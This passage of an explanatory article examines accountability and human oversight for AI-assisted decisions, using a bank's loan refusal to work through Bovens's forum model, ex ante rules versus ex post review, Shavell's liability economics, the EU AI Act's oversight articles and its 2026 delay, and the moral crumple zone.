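# Human oversight and accountability for AI-assisted decisions

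## What does it mean to answer for a decision made with AI?

Accountability for AI-assisted decisions means that people who decide with the help of an artificial intelligence (AI) system must explain their decisions to someone else and can face consequences for them. Human oversight is the part of accountability in which a person or body gathers evidence about a system or a decision and evaluates it. Scholars of public administration developed much of the vocabulary for ministers and civil servants, and philosophers and lawyers have since applied it to software. Accountability matters wherever a person signs off on a system's recommendation, as happens in hiring, medicine, criminal sentencing and lending.

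Suppose a customer applies to a bank for a loan. An AI system compares her income, debts and payment history with those of past borrowers, estimates how likely she is to default, and recommends refusal. A loan officer reads the recommendation and refuses the loan. When the customer asks why, somebody may owe her an answer, and the officer's manager or a regulator may want one too.

Some banks already work roughly like this. In 2025, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held workshops with 13 of them, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the models supported human decisions, though banks sometimes automated small retail loans. These are the banks' own accounts, and Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, caution against generalising from so small a sample.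 PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks also let AI draft memos for business loans, often without updating their own rules.

### Assisted and automated decisions

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person formally makes based on an AI system's recommendation, score or analysis. In a fully automated decision, the system's output takes effect without a person considering the case, as when software rejects an online application within seconds.

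Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, even if a person signs it. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, has published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) under the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. For human involvement to be meaningful, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) requires a person who reviews the decision while it can still change, has the authority to change it, understands the system's logic and limits, and takes the relevant data into account. Every decision needs this review, so spot checks are not enough. A loan officer who clicked "refuse" whenever the system recommended it would probably fail the test, and her refusals would count as solely automated.

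In practice, human oversight can be looser. At some of the banks in the ECB workshops, the "human in the loop" (the usual term for a person placed inside an automated process) only explained the credit decision to customers who asked. Those banks are subject to EU law, but under the ICO's criteria this would not count as human involvement in the decision, because the person steps in after it has been made.

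Even an officer who studies every file with care does not by herself make the decision accountable, because she may never have to explain a refusal to anyone. A bank can also owe a full explanation for a refusal that no employee saw. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider retaining overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop.

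### A decision-maker and a forum

Most of this literature starts from a definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which predates current AI systems and was written with the European Union's institutions in mind. Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and proposed to use it for one specific social relation, between a decision-maker and a forum. The decision-maker, whom Bovens calls the actor and many other writers call the agent, has a duty to explain and justify conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the decision-maker may then face consequences. Either side can be a person or an organisation, and superiors, courts, audit offices and journalists can all be forums.

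At the bank, the officer tells her credit manager what the system recommended and what she checked. The manager asks why a missed payment from four years ago weighed so heavily, then either upholds the refusal or reopens the case. Each part of the definition is necessary. If the officer writes her reasons in a file that nobody opens, the bank has a record, but she has not accounted for the decision to anyone. A leaflet on how the bank uses AI is not an account either, because it is written for the general public and gives nobody a way to ask questions.

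Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the decision-maker is only passing on information. But he prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", because ombudsmen, the officials who investigate complaints, often secure redress without the power to punish, and many forums praise or reward. So a manager who has never disciplined an officer can still hold officers to account, as long as she could act on what she hears.

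Accountability usually follows a delegation of power. Shareholders entrust the bank to a board, the board hires managers, and a manager authorises the officer to grant or refuse loans up to some limit. Each then answers to whoever delegated power to them. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, say that accountability often acts as a counterweight to a logically prior delegation. For simplicity, they treat the forum and the party that delegated the power as the same, while granting that the two can differ.

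They do differ in the loan case, because the customer never gave the bank power to judge her creditworthiness on her behalf. She is like the courts and professional associations that Bovens cites as forums that call people to account without having delegated anything to them. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, illustrates the problem with a finding by the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane that the World Bank answers very well to the governments that authorise it and very poorly to the people its decisions affect. Its defenders and critics both talk about accountability, but they mean accountability to different groups. A commercial bank could likewise report impeccably to its board and regulator while giving no account to the customer it turned down.

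### What has to be in place

Novelli and colleagues treat accountability as a relation of answerability, the duty to give reasons to someone entitled to ask for them. They say it has three necessary conditions: authority recognition, interrogation and limitation of power.

Authority recognition is mutual. The bank gives the officer authority to decide, and she accepts that the bank will hold her to account for how she uses it. Both must also accept the standards and procedures as legitimate. Without this recognition, an officer who explains a refusal out of kindness, and is free to stop, is not accountable to the customer, however good her explanations are.

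Interrogation means being open to scrutiny by others. An officer who thinks a case over alone and concludes that she acted properly has only examined her conscience. For Novelli and colleagues, being accountable only to oneself amounts to not being accountable. AI makes this condition especially hard to meet, because a manager may be free to ask any question and still get only the system's score in reply. The value of questioning then depends on whether the officer can explain the recommendation.

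The remaining condition, limitation of power, is that the forum can monitor how the decision-maker uses her delegated power and evaluate the results, so that she cannot use it arbitrarily. Suppose the manager may question the officer about single cases but may not review her refusals as a whole or act on the findings. The officer would have to answer questions about those cases, but her discretion would remain as wide as before.

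### The loan refusal, feature by feature

These conditions determine whether an accountability relation exists. Novelli and colleagues describe a particular relation using seven features, each tied to a question. In their example, a bank that uses AI is accountable to a customer for its creditworthiness algorithm, on the ground that the data were discriminatory. The customer asks for an explanation and may get the decision revised. If a loan officer is also involved, the same loan refusal creates at least two accountability relations.

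| Feature | The officer answers to her manager | The bank answers to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Context (what for?) | Lending, with AI as decision support | Lending, with AI as decision support |
| Range (about what?) | Her use of the recommendation in this case | The refusal and the scoring system behind it |
| Agent, i.e. decision-maker (who?) | The loan officer | The bank |
| Forum (to whom?) | The credit manager | The refused customer |
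| Standard (according to what?) | The bank's lending policy; care in checking the file | Discrimination and data protection law; accuracy of the data |
| Process (how?) | File review and interview | Request for an explanation; complaint |
| Implications (what follows?) | Approval, correction, retraining or discipline | Confirmation or revision of the refusal; possibly compensation |

Context comes first because the other entries depend on it. Novelli and colleagues specify it by field, the system's function and its level of autonomy. If the bank switched from decision support to full automation, the officer would no longer have a column, but the bank still would.

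Answering for a decision made with AI is different from answering for the AI system itself. AI systems go through design, development and deployment, and different people do the work at each stage. A loan officer who uses the system takes part only in deployment. If the model gives low scores to everyone from a certain district because the bank once lent little there, her manager can fairly ask why she did not notice the pattern. But the bank, or the firm that sold it the system, should explain why the developers trained the model on those data.

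When work is spread like this, so many people contribute to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it. The literature calls this the problem of many hands. There may also be several forums to answer to, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The manager may praise a refusal as prudent while the customer calls it unfair, and both may be right by their own standards.

Standards are probably the hardest part of accountability to specify. Lechterman argues that accountability mainly serves to verify compliance with standards people have already settled, and that no theory of accountability can supply them. He imagines a credit-rating algorithm that widens access to credit, reduces arbitrary judgements by loan officers and lowers default rates, but treats certain people unfairly. Whether its operators can give a good account of it depends on how much weight the forum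 gives to intentions, actions and results. A bank using the algorithm could answer every question a customer asks without resolving a disagreement over those weights.

The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 that artificial systems can be accountable without being responsible, since people can correct or delete a system that behaves badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives the main objection, Deborah Johnson's, that treating the machine as the party at fault draws attention away from the people who built and deployed it. The proposal also leaves out most of the relation that Bovens defines as accountability. A bank that deletes a faulty scoring model has imposed a consequence of sorts, but the customer who was refused still has no justification for the decision, and only the bank can give her one.

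### Four goals, and where oversight sits

Policymakers use accountability for different ends, and Novelli and colleagues sort these into four goals.

Compliance binds the decision-maker to legal, ethical and technical standards. For example, the bank tests its model for discrimination and trains its officers. The goal called report is to record conduct so that someone can later explain and justify it. For the refusal, the bank would keep a file showing the score, the data behind it, what the officer checked and why she agreed. The ICO likewise tells organisations to record how a person took part in a decision. Oversight means examining such material, looking for further evidence and evaluating what the decision-maker did. The credit manager reads the file, compares it with similar applications and questions the officer. Enforcement determines the consequences, which might be a reversed refusal,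 a warning or a fine.

Oversight therefore sits between report and enforcement. Overseers need records to examine, and without their findings any penalty would be a guess. Oversight can take place before or after a decision.

In the loan case, oversight also happens at two levels. Novelli and colleagues count supervision through the interface between person and machine as oversight, so the officer exercises oversight when she checks the AI's recommendation. Her manager, in turn, oversees her. The officer still has to explain the refusal, however carefully she checked the recommendation.

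Novelli and colleagues say that a regime that neglects one of the goals is still valid but becomes a surrogate, such as a purely coercive arrangement in which a forum punishes without hearing an explanation. Some of these surrogates would fail Bovens's stricter definition. The difference matters in practice because regulators of a new technology tend to begin with compliance, and a bank could meet every standard for its scoring system without ever explaining a refusal.

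### Responsibility, liability and transparency

Moral responsibility is about whether someone deserves praise or blame, whereas accountability is about whether they must answer to somebody else. Suppose a software fault swapped two customers' payment records and nothing on the officer's screen could have revealed it. Most theories of moral responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, require a causal contribution, knowledge of the likely consequences and freedom to act otherwise. By these conditions the officer is not to blame, yet she still has to tell her manager what she did. Not all philosophers use the words this way. Lechterman describes a prominent view that nobody can be accountable for something without being responsible for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum holds instead that people can be accountable for what their subordinates, pets or machines have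 caused. Her position fits organisations better, since managers routinely answer for things they did not do.

Liability determines who must pay or make amends for harm. If the bank compensates the customer on condition that nobody discusses the case again, it has met its liability, but she still does not know why it refused her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nissenbaum adds that once people find a liable party, they tend to excuse everyone else, while accountability extends to all who had a part in the outcome.

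Transparency makes information available but does not require anyone to ask about it or judge it. The bank might publish the full code of its scoring model without having to defend the refusal. Bovens regards openness as a very important prerequisite for accountability because forums need information, but the information may not help them much. Lechterman notes that when the online platform Reddit released code showing how its content moderation algorithm worked, prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to interpret it.

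## How does oversight differ from rules set in advance?

An ex ante rule is a requirement that someone must meet before using a system or making a decision. Ex post review examines a decision after someone has made it. For example, a law might require a bank to test its scoring model for discrimination before loan officers use it. If a customer complains two years later that the bank refused her a loan, the test cannot settle whether that refusal was justified.

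### What each can find and miss

Before launch, the bank can use test results, design documents and forecasts about future applicants to estimate how often the model will be wrong, and for which groups. Suppose the model passes because it misjudges only one applicant in twenty. An applicant the bank refuses cannot tell from that figure whether the model misjudged her. A reviewer who opens her file afterwards can see the score, the data and the officer's notes, and may discover that a clerk entered somebody else's missed payments. No test of the model would have found this error, because the model worked as its developers intended.

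However, a reviewer can rarely check whether the prediction behind a refusal was right. The bank's accounts show when a borrower defaults, but nobody finds out when the bank refuses someone who would have repaid. The reviewer therefore has to judge whether the refusal was reasonable given what the officer knew or should have known. A reviewer who looks at one file at a time can also miss that the model penalises a district, because each refusal may look defensible by itself. Tests on thousands of applications and reviews of many refusals at once are better at finding such patterns.

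A rule set in advance can prevent harm that reversing a decision later cannot undo. For example, a customer may lose the house she wanted to buy while the bank considers her complaint. But whoever writes the rule has to foresee what could go wrong, including uses that nobody has planned yet.

The two approaches also place the burden on different people. Under an advance rule, the developer or the bank must show that the system meets the standard before any harm occurs, even if the system would never have caused any. Review after the fact often starts only when the affected person notices a problem and complains, and that person may also have to prove the case.

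Australia's Robodebt scheme was an extreme case of this. *Accountable AI* (Constantino, 2025) describes how the federal government introduced the automated system in 2016 to recover welfare overpayments. The system compared benefit records with annual tax data and miscalculated what people owed. People who could not show that the calculation was wrong ended up with a debt. They could contest it afterwards, but the burden of proof was on them, even though no official had verified the system's results. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in November 2019, and the government had to return the money. Because the method itself was faulty, a competent check before launch would probably have helped more than any number of separate appeals.

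### Oversight can come first

Novelli and colleagues' definition of oversight includes the forum's advance control of the decision-making process, so oversight, like rules, can come before a decision. For example, a credit manager who studies a model's test results and forbids her officers to use it has exercised oversight before any customer applies.

A standard is easier to distinguish from an examination. "Test the model for discrimination" is a standard. Someone who reads the test report and asks why the developers left out applicants under 25 is carrying out an examination, which can happen before or after launch. The same standard can be used both times. A manager may use it to decide whether to approve the model, and a court may use it years later to judge the refusal of an applicant.

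Novelli and colleagues distinguish between proactive and reactive accountability. Proactive accountability specifies in advance what an accountable AI system should look like. It emphasises compliance and preliminary checks, and it requires organisations to divide roles and lines of command clearly. Reactive accountability starts after an event, such as a wrongful refusal, and concerns what the people involved must then do. It emphasises explanations and consequences, and oversight takes the form of a retrospective review, for example by a court.

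Lawmakers and organisations write both kinds down in advance, but people carry them out at different times. If the bank adopts a complaints procedure in January and a customer uses it in June, the procedure is still reactive.

Novelli and colleagues, following Bovens, add that proactive accountability treats accountability as a virtue a system should have, while reactive accountability treats it as a mechanism, namely the relation between a decision-maker and a forum.

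### The advance duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024, the European Union's general law on AI, combines both kinds of accountability. Novelli and colleagues judged that the proactive kind prevailed in the draft Act, and cited its articles on risk and quality management. The Act imposes stricter duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these, including systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness.

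Most of these duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A bank that builds its own scoring model is a provider, but one that buys a model is usually a deployer, the Act's word for an organisation that uses a system, and has fewer duties.

Article 9 requires providers to run a risk management system. They must identify the foreseeable risks that the AI system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and test the system against performance metrics chosen beforehand. For a scoring model, the developers might ask whether old lending data would lower the scores of people from one district, decide how large a gap they will tolerate, and check the model against that limit. Providers must continue this work for as long as the system is in use, so even a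 rule set in advance can require work after launch.

The quality management requirements in Article 17 concern the organisation more than the model. The provider must have written procedures for design, testing and data handling, and must set out which managers and staff are responsible for what. If something goes wrong with a refusal, these documents may help a reviewer find the person who should explain it.

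Before the system goes on the market or into service, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets the requirements. The provider of a credit scoring model does this assessment itself. Among the uses in Annex III, outside bodies currently assess only biometric systems, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act. Self-assessment may well improve a model, but the provider answers to someone else only when an authority requests the documents and questions them, which may be long after the model has begun to affect customers.

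### When the high-risk duties apply

The high-risk duties, including those on human oversight in Articles 14 and 26, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, the amending regulation entered into force and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The regulation's stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, and that keeping the original date would have raised costs significantly.

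Older systems are exempt from the high-risk duties unless somebody significantly changes their design after the deadline. The exemption would cover a scoring model that the bank puts into service in November 2027. A vendor that has lawfully supplied a model to one bank by the deadline may keep supplying the unchanged model to others. Banks update their scoring models, so how long the exemption lasts may depend largely on which changes count as significant. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

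The amendments also weakened an advance duty that already applies. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy, but do not have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. A bank that offers its loan officers a suitable course could comply even if some still cannot interpret a score.

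Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that EU banks welcomed the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly buy time. People who want stricter rules could also object to the delay, since customers have to wait longer for the protection.

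Until December 2027, a customer whom a scoring model treats unfairly must rely on other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination. Novelli and colleagues expected reactive accountability to prevail in the EU eventually, as legislators turned general principles into specific legal frameworks. Credit scoring relies more on reactive accountability for now, but because of the delay rather than because legislators have made the law more specific.

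### Regulation beforehand or liability afterwards

Economists of law have long studied a similar choice for accidents. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether society should regulate an activity in advance or make people pay for the harm they cause. Liability is only one possible result of a review after the fact, but much of his reasoning applies to any consequence that depends on someone bringing a case.

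One factor is who knows more about the risk. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the people who create the danger, which makes sense when they understand it best. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives the example of a man who chops down a tree in his backyard. No authority would know much about the chance that the tree will hit his neighbour's garage. Similarly, a bank knows its own customers and products better than a regulator does. But a regulator that examines many banks may have seen faults in scoring models that a single bank has never encountered. And if banks underestimate a risk, the threat of liability will not make them careful enough.

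Another is whether the party at fault could pay. A firm that would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone has too little reason to prevent the harm. A large bank can usually compensate one applicant it wrongly refused, but a small company whose software scores applicants for fifty banks might not be able to compensate everyone its errors affect. The 2026 amendments let all small and medium-sized providers meet the quality management duty in a simplified way, an option the Act had reserved for the very smallest firms. On Shavell's reasoning, the firms least able to pay for harm are among those for which advance rules matter most, so the simplification has a drawback if it lowers the standard in practice.

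Liability tends to have lower administrative costs than regulation, because courts act only when harm occurs, whereas a regulator must check compliance whether or not it does. Shavell's *Negligence v. Regulation* (2011) gives the example of a restaurant where a sprinkler system would remove all danger to people from fire. If the owner installs one for fear of being found negligent, there are no injuries and no lawsuits to pay for, but under regulation an inspector would still have to visit.

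The last factor is the chance that no one sues the party at fault. This happens when victims cannot trace the harm to its source, when the harm appears only after many years, or when it is spread so widely that no single victim finds it worthwhile to sue. This is probably the most important of the four factors for credit decisions, and a small calculation shows why.

### When victims do not complain

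Suppose the customer needs the loan to keep her shop open, and a wrongful refusal would cost her 100,000. For applications like hers, the chance of a wrongful refusal is 10%. The bank could reduce that chance to 4% by paying 3,000 for an independent check of the data. The expected harm would fall from 10,000 to 4,000, a saving of 6,000, which is twice the cost of the check.

If every victim complained and received full compensation, the bank would save that 6,000 itself and would pay for the check. If only one victim in three complains, the check reduces the bank's expected compensation from about 3,333 to 1,333. The bank would save 2,000, but the check costs 3,000, so it skips the precaution. The check is as useful as before, but most of the benefit now goes to people the bank would never have compensated.

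With these numbers, the bank breaks even when half the victims complain. A court could restore the incentive by tripling the compensation, if it knew how many victims stay silent. A supervisor could also look for errors without waiting for complaints. If she examined more than a quarter of the wrongful refusals that nobody had complained about, caught every error and made the bank compensate the customers, the check would again save the bank more than it cost. Real reviewers miss some errors, so they would have to examine more. Alternatively, a regulator could require the check.

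Many people see no reason to complain because they never learn that AI played a part. The shop owner at least knows that the bank refused her, although she may assume that an officer assessed her business plan. A customer who is charged a higher interest rate because of a faulty score may not suspect anything. The chance that such people complain is close to zero, so a review that begins with a complaint does not protect them, and no multiple of the compensation will change the bank's calculation.

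Some advance rules give people the information they need to complain. Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III helps to make a decision about them. In the United States, the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 would have required the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, to publish a repository of information on critical decisions made with automated systems. Novelli and colleagues cite the repository as proactive reporting because consumers could use it before choosing whom to deal with.

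Organisations can also sue where individuals would not know they had a case. SyRI, a Dutch government system, combined data on people's work, taxes, housing, education and benefits to flag possible welfare fraud. The human rights organisation NJCM and others took the state to court and won. Constantino notes that SyRI was unlawful partly because the government did not disclose how it worked.

### Why combine them

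Shavell's model shows when combining liability with regulation works better than using either alone. Each party spends an amount *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that would cause harm *h*. Society does best when *x* minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But a party with assets *y* whose victims sue with probability *q* minimises *x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*. It spends too little on care whenever some victims do not sue or the harm exceeds its assets. A regulator could require more, but it does not know how much harm each party might cause, so it has to set one standard for all.

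In his numerical example, the possible harm ranges evenly from $10,000 to $100,000. A regulator acting alone should require everyone to spend $86.12 on care. That amount is right for a party that would cause the average harm of $55,000, but too much for safer parties and too little for more dangerous ones. When regulation and liability are used together, everyone must meet a standard and also remains liable.

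| Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better if used alone | Best standard under joint use | Parties for whom the standard matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those who would cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those who would cause less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | Everyone |

In the first two cases, combining regulation and liability works best. The regulator can set a fairly low standard because the more dangerous parties exceed it anyway for fear of lawsuits. In the third case, liability is too weak to add anything to regulation. The amounts are invented, but the pattern suggests that rules set in advance should be stricter where victims are less likely to complain.

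Ex post review can still be useful where hardly any of the bank's customers complain. If deterrence were its only purpose, as it is in the model, good advance rules would be enough in such cases. But a review can also reverse a particular refusal and give the customer reasons for it, which no standard set in advance can do. It can also reveal faults that nobody foresaw when the standard was written.

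Doing both costs more, and Novelli and colleagues warn of accountability surpluses, in which procedures pile up inefficiently. A bank that documents the same test separately for several authorities does not become more accountable each time. This duplication is a reason to let the authorities share documents, but a weak reason to accept compliance with the advance rules as a full answer to a complaint. Shavell observes that meeting regulatory requirements does not, as a general legal principle, make a party immune from liability. If the same principle holds for AI-assisted lending, the bank cannot answer the shop owner by producing its model's conformity assessment, and will have to justify its decision to refuse the loan.

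## Who reviews the decision, and who reviews the reviewer?

When the shop owner asks the bank to justify its refusal, the bank's answer depends largely on the loan officer who approved the AI system's recommendation. She checks the system by comparing its recommendation with the application and deciding whether to follow it. She is also accountable for that check, which means showing others what she looked at and why it satisfied her.

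Suppose the shop sells ice cream at a seaside resort and earns most of its money in summer. The system learned mainly from people with monthly salaries, so it treats the quiet winter as a collapse in income. An officer who notices this, phones the owner and confirms last summer's takings has checked the system well. But unless she records why she granted the loan, she will struggle to defend it if the shop defaults. A colleague who glances at the score and types "income declining, recommendation plausible" has checked almost nothing, even though the file looks tidy.

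The roles can also conflict. If the credit manager asks for written reasons only when an officer overrides the system, agreeing becomes safer because officers don't have to justify it. The manager could reduce that pressure by also questioning officers about some of the recommendations they followed.

### From the loan officer to the court

After the officer, several others may examine the refusal. Arrangements vary between banks and countries, but the chain might look like this:

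| Who | What they can see | What they can do | To whom they answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | The application, the score and any explanation on her screen | Follow or reject the recommendation; ask the customer for documents | The credit manager |
| Credit manager, who supervises the team | The file, the officer's notes and the team's other refusals | Reopen the case; retrain or discipline the officer; report a suspected fault | Senior management |
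| Internal audit | Samples of files from every team, test results and system logs | Report to the board and recommend changes, but usually not reverse a refusal | The board |
| Regulator | Whatever it requests from this bank and from others | Order changes, restrict the system's use or fine the bank | The legislature and the courts |
| Court | The evidence in a case that somebody brings | Decide whether the refusal was lawful; award compensation | Higher courts, and the public through published reasons |

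Only the officer acts before the refusal takes effect, so only she can prevent it. The others can at most correct it later, perhaps after the summer is over.

Most later reviewers know less about the shop but can compare more decisions. The credit manager may notice that one officer has followed all of the last 200 recommendations she received. An internal auditor may find that every team refuses seasonal businesses unusually often, which suggests a problem with the system or the training rather than with one officer. A regulator could discover the same fault at six banks that use the same vendor. A court usually studies a single case, but it may order the bank to hand over documents that the shop owner could not have obtained herself.

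Reviewers rely heavily on records that somebody else made. If the officer's note mentions falling income but not the season, her manager will see only the falling income, and the auditor will count one completed check. Extra reviewers add little unless one of them occasionally goes back to the application, or to the customer, and assesses the case before looking at the score.

### What the AI Act requires

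Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act divide the work of oversight between the provider and the deployer.

Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider must develop a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider builds some oversight measures into the system and specifies others for the deployer. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking. According to *Human oversight of AI* in the psychology magazine In-Mind, they will be responsible for detecting errors, discriminatory outcomes and other outputs that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. In the loan case, the provider should tell the bank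 that scores are less reliable for seasonal businesses, and the software should let an officer lend despite a low score.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act does not list qualifications. For a loan officer, competence would presumably mean understanding both lending and the score, and authority would mean that she can grant the loan against the recommendation. Support should include enough time and somebody to ask. The bank must also monitor the system. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, if using the system may endanger people's health, safety or rights, the bank must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

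The 2026 amendments weakened the Act's general rule on AI literacy but left these requirements intact, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. Once Article 26 applies, a bank may not assign oversight of the system to officers who cannot interpret a score.

Companies may find it hard to prove that they comply. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. A chart shows that the officer reports to the credit manager, but not whether she has ever overridden the system or has time to. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody specifies who the overseer is. She writes that at many companies it is an existing employee, and that some have brought back, as contractors, senior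 staff they had let go. Such people may know the work very well, but contractors may be reluctant to contradict the managers who renew their contracts.

Lawyers disagree about how far the two articles overlap. Some may read Article 14 as binding only developers. Constantino argues that the oversight requirements bind both parties, because oversight by one alone would defeat its purpose, but he concedes that it is too early to know how the articles will work in practice. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) finds that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly, and that its focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes. A provider can put a warning about automation bias on the screen, but it may not know that the bank allows eight minutes per file.

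Both articles cover checking decisions in much more detail than accountability for those checks. Neither names anyone to whom the officer must explain her check, so the bank has to arrange that itself.

### Many hands and many eyes

In the shop owner's case, the problem of many hands might look like this. The vendor's engineers chose data about people with salaries. The bank's purchasing department overlooked the page on seasonal businesses in the instructions, so the trainers never mentioned it. The credit manager set the eight-minute limit, and the officer agreed with the score. Each can give a true account of only part of the refusal and blame somebody else for the rest.

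*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) describes a similar case. A personnel officer ranks job applicants with software whose limitations nobody has properly explained to her. Her managers encourage her to use it every time and leave her little time for anything else. If asked for her reasons, she can truthfully say that the ranking seemed the fairest and most accurate method available. Loi and Spielkamp think that no reasonable person should accept this answer, because she does not know that the software is unsuited to the post. Punishing her would not produce a better answer. A rejected applicant who can question only the personnel officer will never hear from the managers who made her rely on the software, so the right to ask has to extend to those managers and to the developers.

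Appointing more reviewers does not necessarily help. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) present a framework for human oversight. When they wrote down who would oversee an AI system for hiring, they noticed a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two formally appointed overseers, so that each might leave a problem to the other.

The bank also faces the problem of many eyes, because each forum applies its own standard. The credit manager asks whether the refusal followed the lending policy, and a financial regulator asks whether the bank controls its risks. A court may have to decide whether the bank discriminated, and the shop owner wants to know whether anyone understood her business.

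Reviewers can apply conflicting standards. Suppose a bank removes postcodes from the model it uses to assess applicants because they may reveal ethnicity. An equality body might welcome the change, while a financial regulator might ask why the predictions have become less accurate. The bank may be tempted to satisfy whichever reviewer can impose the largest fine and neglect the customer.

Still, several forums can be better than one, because a fault that is invisible by one standard may be obvious by another. A manager who judges her officers by how many borrowers default will never object to their refusing the ice cream shop, since a refused applicant cannot default. But if the forums do not coordinate, the problem of many hands returns among the reviewers. The credit manager may assume that internal audit tests the model, while the auditors assume that the regulator has looked at it.

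### The moral crumple zone

When many people contribute to a failure, blame often falls on the person closest to it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the term for a person who is blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over its behaviour. The name refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the technological system is protected at the expense of the nearest human operator.

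One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At about 4 am, maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes were useless because a worker had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water level, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that too much water was flowing and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

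Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the workers caused the accident and made it worse. She objects that this story leaves out the people who designed the control room, the managers who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe, and the regulators who had neglected valve maintenance.

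The loan officer could end up in a similar position. Her screen shows a low score and a graph of falling income, but nothing about seasonal businesses. If a newspaper reports the shop owner's story, the bank can say that an employee misjudged the application, send her for training and keep using the system.

But not every reviewer who gets the blame is a moral crumple zone. The operators at Three Mile Island had to interpret confusing alarms in the middle of the night, whereas an officer who is allowed to spend an hour on a file, phone the applicant and overrule the system has real control. It is fair to blame her if she does not bother to examine the file.

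### Does the officer's approval relieve the bank?

A bank might argue that a trained officer who approves a recommendation she had the authority to reject is responsible for the decision. This argument has some merit, because she was the last person who could have prevented the refusal. If last summer's accounts were in the file and she ignored them, she is at fault in a way that the vendor's engineers are not.

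But her fault does not reduce the bank's. The bank chose the system, the training and the eight minutes, and those choices contributed to the refusal whether or not she was careless. The officer must answer to her manager, but the bank must still answer to the shop owner. The more the bank relies on the officer's authority, the more it has to show that her authority was real.

The AI Act broadly supports this view. Its duties in Articles 14 and 26 fall on the provider and the deployer, not on the employee who does the overseeing. Under Article 26, assigning oversight does not affect the deployer's other obligations under EU or national law, so a bank that appoints a competent reviewer must still comply with discrimination law.

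Australia's Robodebt case suggests the same. According to Constantino, the court held that the government had failed in its duty to oversee the system and had relied on it blindly. But the case is weak evidence about reviewers, because no official had verified the debts and the government had no reviewer to blame.

Lawmakers can nevertheless make the bank's argument partly true. In Britain, the rules for solely automated decisions don't apply when a human is meaningfully involved, so the officer's review can change the bank's duties to the customer. The European Commission's 2022 draft directive on AI liability appeared not to apply when a human overseer came between the AI's output and the damage, so companies could have limited their liability under it by adding a reviewer. The Commission withdrew the draft in 2025.

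### How to oversee the overseers

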